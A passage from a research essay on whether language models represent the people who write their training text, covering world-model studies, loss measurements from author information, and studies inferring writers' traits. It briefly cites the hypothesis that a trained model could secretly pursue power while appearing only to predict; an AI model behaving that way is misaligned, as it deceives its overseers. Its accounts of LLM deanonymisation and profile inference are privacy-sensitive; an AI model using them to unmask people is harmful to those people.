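f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

Here f(x) is the network's final-layer activations, and the bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concepts, given the context. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. The activations are therefore a linear mixture of the log probabilities an ideal reader would assign after reading the context. If the writer's attitude is one of the concepts, the activations reflect what such a reader could infer about it from the text.

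The conditions are demanding:

- The network's predictions must match the true probabilities.
- Its output weights must be varied enough to span all its dimensions.
- The text must almost determine the concepts.
- Changing a single token must shift the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

The theorem also assumes that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. The mixture formula lets the context affect the next token directly too, so for the theorem to apply, the concepts would have to include everything in the context that affects the next token, from grammar to mood.

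The requirement that the text almost determine the concepts causes the most trouble for claims about writers. After one forecast of "up", the probability that the stock-market columnist was the optimistic one was only 0.818. The theorem applies best when the text almost identifies the writer, which much ordinary text never does. The concepts are also hard to separate. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), from the same group, points out that many different sets of concepts could produce the same mixture, and narrows the possibilities by assuming that only a few concepts are active at once.

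### Accurate predictions from a poor model of the world

A network may also predict well without a coherent model of what it predicts. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied worlds with a fixed set of states and rules about which moves are legal. They proved that a model which allows exactly the legal next moves after every sequence has recovered the rules. A model that is only almost right may not have recovered them. For example, in a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 disks high, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions but has no information about the board.

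Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks chose a legal turn nearly every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the generated routes, it contained impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. The networks also performed badly when they had to handle detours. By analogy, a language model could write a convincing next sentence in an annoyed customer's message without a consistent representation of that customer.

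Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of one of these networks, which had been trained on random routes, and found that it had a good map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Editing the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection usually changed the next turn to match. The network made illegal turns mainly because its representations of different intersections overlapped, so on long, unfamiliar routes it sometimes used the wrong one. Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

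Incoherent output is therefore weak evidence against an internal model, but that doesn't show that low prediction loss forces a network to form one. In a network of the same size, trained with the same objective but on near-shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 17.1 per cent of intersections to the same standard, although the network did have a working representation of the direction of the destination. What a network represents evidently depends on its data as well as its objective, and it isn't obvious which kind of route ordinary writing resembles more.

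The training objective also affects what a network represents. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a second training task, in which the network predicts its own next hidden state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller networks trained on random routes, the one with this extra task represented the connections between streets better than the one trained only to predict the next token.

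In another study led by Vafa, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a network predicted planetary orbits accurately, but its predictions of the forces on the planets implied a nonsensical law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to the division of each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, because the network never properly learned which tokens represented neighbouring values. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise during training. With a long context, the revised network fitted ellipses to the planet's past positions, as Kepler did, but when they limited it to the most recent positions, it represented forces, as Newton did.

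Both methods predict orbits, and there may be two similar ways to predict a complaint. A network could infer that the customer is annoyed and work out what an annoyed person would write, or it could continue the pattern of the complaint so far. Their predictions would differ most where the pattern breaks, for instance if the shop apologises halfway through.

### Text without a link to use

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a more fundamental objection. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts to impersonate one of the islanders, managing small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never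 seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, and they conclude that a system trained only on the words cannot learn it.

Andreas accepts that models have no direct access to writers' intentions, but replies that intentions leave evidence in text. Models also learn grammar without anyone labeling it for them. The taxi network shows that a network can recover a lot of structure from form alone. It learned only from symbols for routes, yet Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of intersections from its activations with an R² of 0.988.

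The network recovered a structure, but researchers needed a map to establish that the structure was Manhattan. Similarly, a language model might have an internal state that plays the same role as annoyance in predicting reviews but has no other connection to annoyance. The octopus argument seriously challenges the claim that such a model understands the customer. It is much weaker against the claim that the model represents the customer, which in the sense used here requires only usable information. The islanders' messages were also unusually poor training data, whereas current chatbots can discuss bears and sticks because people have written a great deal about both.

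### Texts with no single writer

No single person's intentions explain some texts. Lawyers for both sides revise a contract, hundreds of volunteers edit an encyclopedia article, and a program fills in the weather report. Language models now also write some of the text on the web.

The mixture formula still applies, because z can stand for a committee, a template or a chatbot. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) compares a model's training data to the view from a camera. To predict what the camera will show, a model needs information about the world in front of the camera and about the camera itself, which stands for how developers collected and filtered the text. The model has reason to represent minds only where they help explain the words. Networks also infer the states of hidden Markov processes, which have no minds.

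Machine-written text may still carry information about people, since the models that wrote it learned from people. But a model that continues such text is predicting another model, perhaps without the user realising. Hubinger and colleagues regard this as a safety problem because the predicted model might be harmful.

Texts that show only one side of an exchange pose a different difficulty. In an experiment with two automata, Ehrlich and colleagues removed one automaton's tokens from the data. An ideal predictor of the full exchange needed eight dimensions, with a separate belief state for each automaton. With one side hidden, it needed about 22 because it could no longer track the two separately. The trained networks also used more dimensions when one side was hidden. A model that reads only a customer's half of a correspondence may likewise have no separate representation of the customer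 to learn.

### Why inference fails

Andreas gave three reasons why language models in 2022 often failed to infer a writer's state. The hidden variables are hard to learn without labels, their context windows were too short to contain a person's full set of beliefs and goals, and a network performs a fixed amount of computation for each token.

Researchers who tried to learn grammar from unlabelled text found that their programs often settled on the wrong structure, and that a few dozen labelled examples helped enormously. Andreas suggested labelling some documents with their writers' beliefs and goals. The theorem of Nielsen and colleagues on near-identical predictions shows that the ambiguity about which structure to learn remains even as the loss approaches its minimum.

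Context length is much less of a problem than it was. Andreas described context windows of a few thousand tokens, whereas Qwen3.5-9B, one of the open models that Balcells and colleagues used, accepts 262,144, enough for several novels. However, a longer window doesn't make a three-sentence review provide more evidence about its writer.

Having a fixed amount of computation per token now limits assistants less than it limits prediction in pretraining. Planning how to reach a goal can take a long search, which a network with a fixed number of layers can't always complete in one pass. As Hubinger and colleagues note, a model that writes out its reasoning can use many passes. Andreas worried that this written reasoning would use up the context, but longer context windows have made that less of a problem. In ordinary pretraining, the model still has to predict each of the writer's tokens in a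 single pass. If a chess columnist thought for an hour before recommending a move, achieving low loss on that move may require more computation than the network can do in one pass.

### What kind of predictor training produces

Hubinger and colleagues list several accounts of what a trained language model might be: a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens tend to follow which, a simulator that selects from a repertoire of people, or a predictive model of the world. It could also be an agent with an aim of its own, such as minimising its loss, writing grammatical sentences or gaining power while appearing only to predict. These accounts imply different behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but loss on the training text may not distinguish between them.

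The authors favour the predictive model of the world, and argue that simulating a single writer would be too narrow for a capable model because what people write depends on their surroundings. To predict the jacket review, a model needs information about zips, shops and refunds as well as the customer's temper. The authors expect the model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, because additional detail improves prediction less and less.

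The simplest form of the heuristic account is harder to defend now that Balcells and colleagues have changed a model's predictions by editing an inferred hidden state. But the taxi network shows that the accounts can overlap. It had an accurate map and a separate representation of direction, but it tracked its position unreliably. Similarly, a language model could have good information about how annoyed customers behave and still lose track of which customer is writing.

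Training favours, rather than forces, representing information about the writer where that information improves prediction. It does so more strongly the more a network can reduce its loss by inferring who is writing. In small networks, training tends to store such information in separate parts that researchers can read and edit. No theorem extends this to a distinct model of a human writer in a network with imperfect loss, so evidence for such a model has to come from experiments on language models.

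## How much of the prediction loss depends on the writer

Training favours representing the writer where this lowers the loss, so the size of the reduction matters. Researchers have measured several such reductions by giving a model extra information about a writer and comparing the loss with and without it. But a model gets most of its information about a writer from the text it is reading, and the effect of that information on the loss is much harder to measure.

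### Being told who the writer is

Suppose a model has read part of a text and someone tells it who the writer is. For an ideal predictor, the expected saving on the next token is the conditional mutual information:

I(x_next; z | context) = H(x_next | context) − H(x_next | z, context)

H is the entropy, the lowest average loss any predictor could achieve using only the information after the bar. The difference measures what the context had not already revealed about the writer. If the first page of a letter makes it obvious the writer is a furious tenant, telling the model so barely lowers its loss on the second page, even if the model uses the tenant's fury to predict every sentence.

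The full value of modelling writers is how much lower the model's loss is than that of a predictor that ignores who wrote the text. As a text goes on, this value tends to rise, while the further reduction in loss from being told the writer tends to fall. In the example of the two stock-market columnists, inferring the writer from one word of evidence lowers the loss by 0.184 bits per forecast, and a byline would lower it by another 0.214. After two words, the figures are 0.263 and 0.135. So if a byline barely lowers a model's loss, either the writer hardly matters or the model has already inferred who is writing.

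Knowing who wrote a long text can reduce an ideal predictor's average loss per token only slightly. If each of the world's eight billion people is equally likely to be the writer before the first token, the bound on the mixture's total loss implies that knowing the writer would save the predictor at most 33 bits over the entire text. For a text of a thousand tokens, that is at most 0.033 bits per token on average, even if every sentence depends heavily on the writer.

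People often confuse the two quantities because only one of them is easy to measure. Anyone can add the writer's name or history to a model's input and measure how far the loss falls. The other quantity requires a blind predictor, which would use the context for grammar, topic and facts but ignore what the same words imply about the writer. Nobody has agreed on how to build one, because the same sentence often carries both kinds of information. "The zip broke on the second day" reports a fact about a jacket and also gives the customer a reason to be annoyed. A predictor that saw only the last few words would miss most of the evidence about the writer, but it would miss the topic too. Researchers could instead train a network on documents stitched together from different people's sentences, but those documents would also lack coherent arguments. These two baselines would give different estimates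 of how much modelling the writer reduces the loss.

### Reading a writer's earlier posts

In *Human Language Modeling*, Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022) measured how much a writer's earlier posts improve a model's predictions. They collected posts by about 100,000 Facebook and Twitter users, each of whom had written at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. They built HaRT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 modified to read a user's posts in order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens. After each block, HaRT updates a list of numbers called the user state, which affects how it processes the next block. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary GPT-2 further on the same posts, one at a time.

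On text from 2,000 users who were not in the training data, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 48.51 and HaRT had 26.11, which is 46 per cent lower. HaRT's loss was 0.89 bits per token lower, at 4.71 rather than 5.60, a reduction of about 16 per cent. The further training on social media posts had already reduced GPT-2's loss by 1.26 bits per token, so adapting to this general kind of writing reduced the loss more than adding the individual's history did.

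HaRT cannot have achieved this by recognising users from its training data. The reduction in loss also comes to 890 bits over a thousand tokens, far more than the 33 bits needed to identify one person among eight billion. The earlier posts must have supplied a lot of information that HaRT could not get elsewhere, such as the name of a user's dog.

Much of that information may have little to do with the writer's mind. Someone who posted about a football match an hour ago will probably post about it again, and many users repeat greetings, hashtags and favourite phrases. HaRT also had more context, since it could draw on up to eight blocks of text while GPT-2 started each post with nothing before it. Longer contexts help with other kinds of text too. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how uncertainty about the next token falls as the context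 grows in two standard collections, one of simple stories and one of Wikipedia articles. HaRT's perplexity fell a lot when the history grew from two blocks to four, and less from four to eight. This pattern would appear if the model was gradually learning about the user, but also if it was finding more passages on the same topic.

Some of the gain probably reflects information about the person, since researchers could use the user state to estimate a user's age and one personality trait. HaRT also did slightly better than GPT-2 at classifying the stance of a single post when neither model had any history (70.8 versus 68.6 out of 100). Training on people's histories had apparently made HaRT better at reading one post in isolation.

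HaRT is tiny by current standards. Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues noted in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models* (2024) that developers had not yet pretrained larger models such as GPT-4 with this kind of information about authors.

### Personal vocabularies and phrases

Two earlier experiments with Reddit users reduced perplexity by only about 5 per cent. Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Value of Personalized Word Embeddings*, gave a model personal representations of words for each of 100 very active users. The word "health" was close to "insurance" and "reform" for one user, and to "professional" and "mental" for another. Perplexity fell from 65.53 to 62.43. Doubling the size of the general word representations instead lowered it to 64.21, so extra capacity might explain about two fifths of the gain.

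They also broke the results down by type of word:

| Words predicted | Change in perplexity with personal representations |
|---|---|
| Perception, such as "see" and "hear" | −10.9% |
| Punctuation | −6.4% |
| Emotion | −6.3% |
| Nouns | −5.5% |
| Thinking, such as "know" and "because" | −0.1% |
| Drives, such as achievement and power | +1.3% |

The improvement on nouns probably reflects what people write about, and the improvement on punctuation reflects their habits. The improvement on emotion words is more relevant to the thesis, but a user who often posts in a support group will use many of them, so a model could predict them better without representing that user's feelings. Welch and colleagues did not try to separate topic from style.

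The other experiment used an even simpler picture of the user. Shao, Mantravadi and colleagues (2020), in *Examination and Extension of Strategies for Improving Personalized Language Modeling via Interpolation*, combined a general model of Reddit comments with a separate model for each of 3,265 users. Each personal model only counted words and sequences of two or three words in the user's comments from 2016. The combined prediction was a weighted average:

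P = α × P_personal + (1 − α) × P_general

On comments from 2018, adjusting the weight α for each user lowered the average user's perplexity by 5.2 per cent and improved predictions for about 80 per cent of users. Phrase counts contain no explicit beliefs or goals, so a gain of this size is possible without modelling anyone's mind.

Neither method gave the model a user's most recent posts, so neither could pick up the topics the user was currently writing about. This may explain much of the difference from HaRT's result, although the models and data also differed.

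### The person or the topic

One way to separate the person from the topic is to replace a user's history with someone else's. This only works if the other history covers similar topics, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, showed. Their model sorted news articles into 15 categories with the help of six other articles from the same user. They then substituted various other histories:

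| History supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched by category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

A person's own history beat a random user's by 10 percentage points, but the category labels of the six articles alone reproduced 86 per cent of that gap. When the researchers matched the substitute articles for category and content, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. In a separate test on users the model had not seen in training, a user's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, which is consistent with no advantage.

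These results measure accuracy at sorting articles, which may depend on topic much more than ordinary prediction does. The control is also strict, because a similar user may share the original user's opinions as well as their subjects. The comparison therefore removes some of the information about writers that the thesis is about, and measures only the value of knowing this particular person rather than someone like them. Still, HaRT's reduction of 0.89 bits has not been tested against such a control, and it could shrink a great deal if it were.

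Romanova and colleagues also found that hiding information from a finished model can exaggerate how much that information is worth. When they hid the histories from a model trained to use them, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A model trained without histories was only 2.3 points less accurate than the model that had them, because it had learned to work without them. Removing a network's information about writers could exaggerate the value of that information in the same way.

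*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) also studies a larger model and measures something other than loss. It compares users' real replies to posts with replies that the open model Llama-3.1-8B wrote for them. The model could learn the general shape of a reply without information about the user, but it needed the user's history to capture their style and stance. Once the model had been trained further, adding a written biography to the history helped little, evidently because the model could extract most of what it needed from the user's own words.

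### Naming the source of a text

A broad description of a text's origin can also improve a model's predictions. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models* (2026) reports that perplexity fell by an average of 58 per cent for seventeenth-century Italian, and by 17 per cent for eighteenth-century Russian, when researchers put a short statement of language and period before each sentence. Such a statement identifies a large group of writers rather than an individual, and some of the improvement may come from having any text at all before an isolated sentence.

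Giving a model this information during training doesn't help it predict text later when the information is missing. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues trained a model on web pages with the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of each page, then removed the names for the last tenth of training. Tested without names, the model had a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.2 for a model trained entirely without them.

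Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, found the same pattern under more controlled conditions. They generated artificial texts from 32 related grammars and sometimes put labels identifying the grammar before a text. Networks trained with the labels had a substantially lower loss when the labels were present at testing. When the labels were absent, their loss was about the same as that of a network trained without them.

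It is easier to compare these results as savings in bits:

| Source | Information given | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|
| *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models* | Language and century, Italian | 1.25 bits |
| Soni and colleagues | The user's earlier posts | 0.89 bits |
| *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models* | Language and century, Russian | 0.27 bits |
| Shao and colleagues | Counts of the user's phrases | 0.08 bits |
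| Welch and colleagues | Personal word representations | 0.07 bits |
| Gao and colleagues | Website, during training only | −0.01 bits |

The comparison is rough because the models divide text into tokens differently and some of the figures come from average percentages. The two largest reductions in loss came from experiments in which the model would otherwise have had only a single sentence or post to predict from, as we would expect from the formula for conditional mutual information. None of the figures estimates the full value of modelling writers, because every baseline model could already infer something about the writer from the text it was given.

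### What the average hides

Most tokens depend mainly on spelling, grammar, topic or fact. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on the writer's intention, and that inferring the intention raises the probability of the correct token from 10 to 90 per cent. This reduces the loss on that token by 3.17 bits, but reduces the average loss by only about 0.003 bits per token. Lowering perplexity from 13.3 to 13.2 reduces the average loss by more than three times as much, and few people would think that improvement worth mentioning.

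Such tokens can matter much more when a model writes than during training. Suppose a model in training predicts that an angry customer will ask for a replacement, but the letter says "refund". The mistake adds to the loss once, and the model then predicts the rest of the letter from text that includes the correct word. When the model generates the letter itself, it may write "replacement" and base the rest of the letter on the wrong request.

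Two of Higuchi and colleagues' networks had about the same average loss when tested without labels, but they performed very differently when given only a few tokens. Given the first five tokens of a text, the network trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while the network trained with a full set of labels never did. Probes showed that the second network could hardly identify the grammar from so little text, presumably because the labels had often made this unnecessary during training. After 25 tokens, both networks succeeded a little over 80 per cent of the time. These results give the main thesis modest support, since the network that had to infer the source from the text became much better at doing so from a few tokens.

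The same mismatch appears in ordinary language models. Gao and colleagues' model had slightly higher perplexity than the model trained without website names, but it did better on a set of ten tests of knowledge and reasoning, matching a model trained on 50 per cent more text. Random strings worked just as well as the website names, so the model benefited from learning which pages belonged together, and the names' meanings were unnecessary. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that averaging the loss over tokens discards useful information, and uses the individual token losses to better predict how models will perform on other tasks.

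### People are worse at prediction than small models

People have insight into other people but are poor at next-token prediction, which suggests that low loss does not mainly reflect such insight. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. GPT-3 got 56 per cent right, and a model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3, beat every participant. Seven participants who made over 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, did no better than average.

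People were at some disadvantage in the game because they had not studied how the models divide words into tokens. Counting only whole-word tokens narrowed the gap considerably. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models may also have won because they store more general knowledge than any person has.

Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game to test whether people can assign sensible probabilities to tokens, which guessing a single token doesn't measure. Participants saw two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one from a small GPT-2 model, and stated how likely each was to be the original. From these answers, they estimated that people have a higher perplexity than the small GPT-2. The estimate is uncertain, partly because some players found the scoring confusing and people are generally poor at stating exact probabilities.

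At the time, people nevertheless wrote much more coherently than these models. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor must estimate the probability of every plausible one. A model therefore devotes some of its capacity to patterns that don't affect a text's coherence. So it can have a lower loss than a person while understanding less about the characters in a story.

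### The argument that the last bits are deepest

The writer's state of mind may still become important as the loss gets very low. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best-known version of this argument in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. A program that guesses at random needs eight bits per character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about five, and learning to spell reduces it to three or four. At around two bits, the program's sentences start to make sense. By then, each further improvement is harder to achieve and lowers the average loss by less.

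For example, a model might write that Janelle ate some ice cream "because he likes sweet things". Any reader would notice the mistake, but Gwern calculates that always choosing the right pronoun in such sentences, rather than guessing, would reduce a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Describing a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead is a much worse mistake, but avoiding it reduces the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Gwern expects the remaining loss to include failures of logic, common sense and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. One of the essay's examples is a dinner at which a dozen people scheme against one another.

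This reasoning explains why tiny reductions in loss can require sophisticated inference, but it doesn't establish that most of the remaining reductions do. Gwern assumed that people achieve a loss of about 0.7 bits per character and attributed the gap between models and people, more than 0.4 bits, to understanding that models lacked. But in the prediction games, people had a higher loss than models that understood less, so the difference in loss between a person and a model is a poor measure of how much more one understands than the other.

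A model may also learn some things last because they are rarely useful, even if they are simple. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge and skill, starting with those that are useful most often. *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) likewise attributes the steady fall in loss with model size to increasingly rare features of natural data. Knowing the name of a village's only pub and following a plot among twelve dinner guests are both rarely useful, so a model could learn both late in training, but only following the plot requires representing other people's intentions.

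Some facts about writers are useful so often that even a small network learns them. In 2017, long before language models could follow a complicated story, the network with the sentiment unit was already tracking whether reviewers were pleased. Modelling writers probably helps reduce the loss at every stage, first through simple attitudes and later through more elaborate beliefs and plans.

Gwern raised a related doubt in 2020, that a model might only absorb more facts and never learn to make the harder inferences. GPT-3's abilities persuaded Gwern that this had not happened. Models have improved enormously since then, but developers have also added new forms of post-training and let models reason at length before answering, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the last fractions of a bit contributed.

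### Measuring the loss that depends on minds

One experiment came close to measuring how much a model's social reasoning reduces its prediction loss. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for parameters that matter for theory-of-mind tests. In a typical question, Sam has a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and has not looked inside. The model has to say what is in the bag and what Sam believes is in it. When the researchers overwrote about four in every million parameters in Llama-3.1-8B, its average score on these tests fell from 60.6 to 50.9 per cent. Its perplexity rose only from 6.25 to 6.44, which is an increase in loss of 0.04 bits per token.

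The experiment shows that a model can lose a good deal of its ability on theory-of-mind tests while its average loss barely changes. But the 0.04-bit difference doesn't measure how much theory of mind contributes to prediction. Wu and colleagues deliberately spared parameters that were important for predicting text in general, and perplexity rose significantly when they didn't. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which seldom depend on anyone's false beliefs. Nor was the damage specific to social reasoning, because it also disrupted how the model tracks word positions and made it worse at copying text.

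A better test of the last-bits argument would measure loss on words that depend on a belief or intention. Researchers could write pairs of stories that differ in one early sentence, such as one saying whether Linda has seen David's application for the post she wants, and end with a word that depends on what Linda believes. Other pairs would end with words that depend on an obscure fact or a difficult point of grammar, chosen so that small models predict both kinds of word equally badly. Researchers could then track the loss on each kind as models grow and train for longer. If Gwern is right, words that depend on beliefs or intentions should account for a growing share of the improvement at low loss. If the remaining improvements come mostly from rare facts, that share should stay level or fall.

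Such stories would not show how often ordinary writing depends on somebody's state of mind. To measure that, researchers could apply Romanova and colleagues' controls to prediction loss. They would compare a model's loss on a writer's new posts when it is given that writer's earlier posts and when it is given equally long, closely matched posts by someone else. The writers would have to be new to the model, and researchers would also need to include a model trained without histories in the comparison. Sorting the tokens by what they depend on would then show whether the writer's earlier posts helped the model predict the writer's opinions and plans or mainly names, topics and punctuation.

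## What models infer about a writer's identity, background and stance

Researchers can test what a model infers about a writer by asking the model directly or by looking for the answer in its activations. Attitude is the easiest place to start, because reviewers' star ratings record it.

### The sentiment unit

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported the sentiment unit that Andreas later cited. They trained the network on Amazon product reviews and tested the unit on film reviews from IMDB. They classified a review as favourable if the unit's value was above a threshold, which gave the right answer for 92.30 per cent of reviews. Using all the network's units raised this only to 92.88 per cent, so almost all the network's information about sentiment was in that single unit.

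A conventional classifier that counted words and short sequences of words scored 91.87 per cent on the same test, so the network's accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds. But that classifier learned from labelled film reviews, while the network had learned to separate favourable from unfavourable reviews without labels. The researchers needed labels only to find the unit and set the threshold. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that, on a similar task with single sentences, a classifier built on the network needed 11 labelled examples to match a system trained on 6,920.

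The unit also did more than add up positive and negative words. When the network processed a sentence saying that 99.8 per cent of something "got lost in the film", the unit's value fell at "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral by itself.

The unit did not fully control the sentiment of the reviews that the network wrote. One review written with the unit held at its negative value opens with "Great little item" and then complains about fitting it to a crib. The network also did less well on reviews of restaurants and other businesses, where a classifier that counted word sequences slightly outperformed it. Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews. *Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) re-examines the unit and urges caution in interpreting single units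 like this one.

### Personal traits in Reddit posts

Inferring a reviewer's attitude is a modest achievement, because reviews are written to express one. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether models could infer things that people had not set out to reveal. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to estimate each user's age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. In one example, a commuter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

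The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4's first guess about a writer was correct 84.6 per cent of the time. When Staab and colleagues allowed three guesses, the best accuracy was about 95 per cent. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

These accuracies apply only where a human reader had already found an answer. The researchers wrote the labels after reading the comments, and they labelled only 1,184 of the 4,160 combinations of user and trait. They rated nearly three quarters of those labels 1 or 2 for difficulty on a five-point scale. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to mention personal details. While labelling, they could see which forum each comment came from and could search the web in the hardest cases, but the models saw only the comments. The 84.6 per cent therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with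 better-informed readers about users whose comments had revealed something personal. It also combines traits of very different difficulty. Over a quarter of the labels concern the user's sex, which random guessing would get right about half the time.

Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on data from PAN, an annual competition in inferring authors' traits. The labels in this data did not depend on the researchers' own reading of the texts. GPT-4 clearly outperformed all the earlier methods.

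Later systems infer much more about each user. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) used agents built on GPT-4 to produce an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, with reported accuracies between 85 and 100 per cent. With so many attributes per user, the profiles probably include many that users had stated outright.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models infer an unstated stance. It reports that two models reliably identified the political alignment of Reddit and Debate.org users, even from discussions that were not explicitly political. A writer's politics evidently affect their writing on other subjects, though perhaps largely through which subjects they choose.

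### Matching accounts to people

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify when two online profiles belonged to the same person. They took users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and built a program to find each user's LinkedIn profile. The program used language models to summarise each user's posts, search for similar profiles and reason about the best candidates. It could return no match when its confidence was low.

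When the researchers adjusted the program so that 99 per cent of its matches were correct, it identified 45.1 per cent of the users. An older method without language models, based on an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, identified 0.1 per cent. The new program identified only 4.4 per cent without the step that reasoned about candidates. Most of its success therefore came from weighing the evidence about a few people rather than noticing a general resemblance.

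It did far worse at linking users across Reddit's film communities, where it found 2.8 per cent of matches at the same standard. Everyone there was discussing films, so the subject alone could not distinguish users, and people had less reason to mention their employers or careers. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the gap only roughly indicates how much the LinkedIn result depends on biographical facts. Lermen and colleagues add that people who link to their LinkedIn pages have made little effort to hide their identities, which makes them easier to find than most pseudonymous users.

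In a separate experiment, an agent with web search tried to identify scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly.

### Facts, style, topic and memory

A model could guess correctly because the writer accidentally revealed a fact, or because of the writer's style or choice of topic. It could also have memorised the text, or something about its writer, during training. Staab and colleagues checked the comments in their study for memorised passages and found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

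Models infer things about writers partly from their style. When Staab and colleagues removed personal details with commercial anonymisation tools, models could still often infer location and age, partly from regional slang. Lermen and colleagues' program recorded writing habits alongside facts and interests. A habit such as never capitalising sentences narrows the search among people who live in Texas and love a particular film, though it can't identify anyone by itself.

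Models can infer a great deal about people from topic alone, without using style. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, gave a language model the adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. The model inferred their party preference, education and employment status better than census-based estimates did, and about as well as human judges. The users had not written the adverts, so the model could not learn from how they expressed themselves and relied instead on associations between groups of people and the things that companies try to sell them. A model reading someone's posts can use similar associations, and may get the person's age or party right without representing anything the person thinks.

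Separating these sources would take controls like those Romanova and colleagues used for reading histories, which replace the writer's texts with another person's on the same topics. GPT-4 and the other chatbots in these studies had also been through post-training, so their guesses don't show what models learn from prediction alone.

### Reading the writer from a network's activations

In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) studied models that had not been trained as assistants, including the small GPT-2. Their labels are also better, because the writers reported their own states of mind. In one dataset, 120 American service workers wrote short essays about how they were feeling and rated how positive and how energetic they felt. A linear model using GPT-2's activations predicted these ratings with correlations of 0.60 for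 positivity and 0.34 for energy, where 1 would be perfect. The linear model was not trained on any other essays by the same person. In a second dataset, people wrote about news articles, and the correlations were 0.69 for empathy and 0.54 for distress.

These results also bear on whether a network keeps its information about a writer in one place. HaRT, the modified GPT-2 that reads a user's posts in order, has a separate user state for storing information about the writer, but that information was easier to recover from its ordinary activations. Predictions of users' general tendencies had an average correlation of 0.38 when made from the user state and 0.60 when made from the ordinary activations averaged over all tokens.

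Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a "user model" inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta, because they wanted to let people see and correct what a chatbot assumes about them. They needed conversations with users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Such data was not readily available, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations, telling them, for example, to make sure each one reflected the user's gender.

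Chen and colleagues added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and trained linear probes to read the user's age from the activations at the last token. They did the same for the other traits. On conversations kept out of training, these reading probes were right 98 per cent of the time for age, 94 per cent for gender, 96 per cent for education and 97 per cent for socioeconomic status. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the wording of the conversations. They also trained control probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added words.

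### Floors, ceilings and headroom

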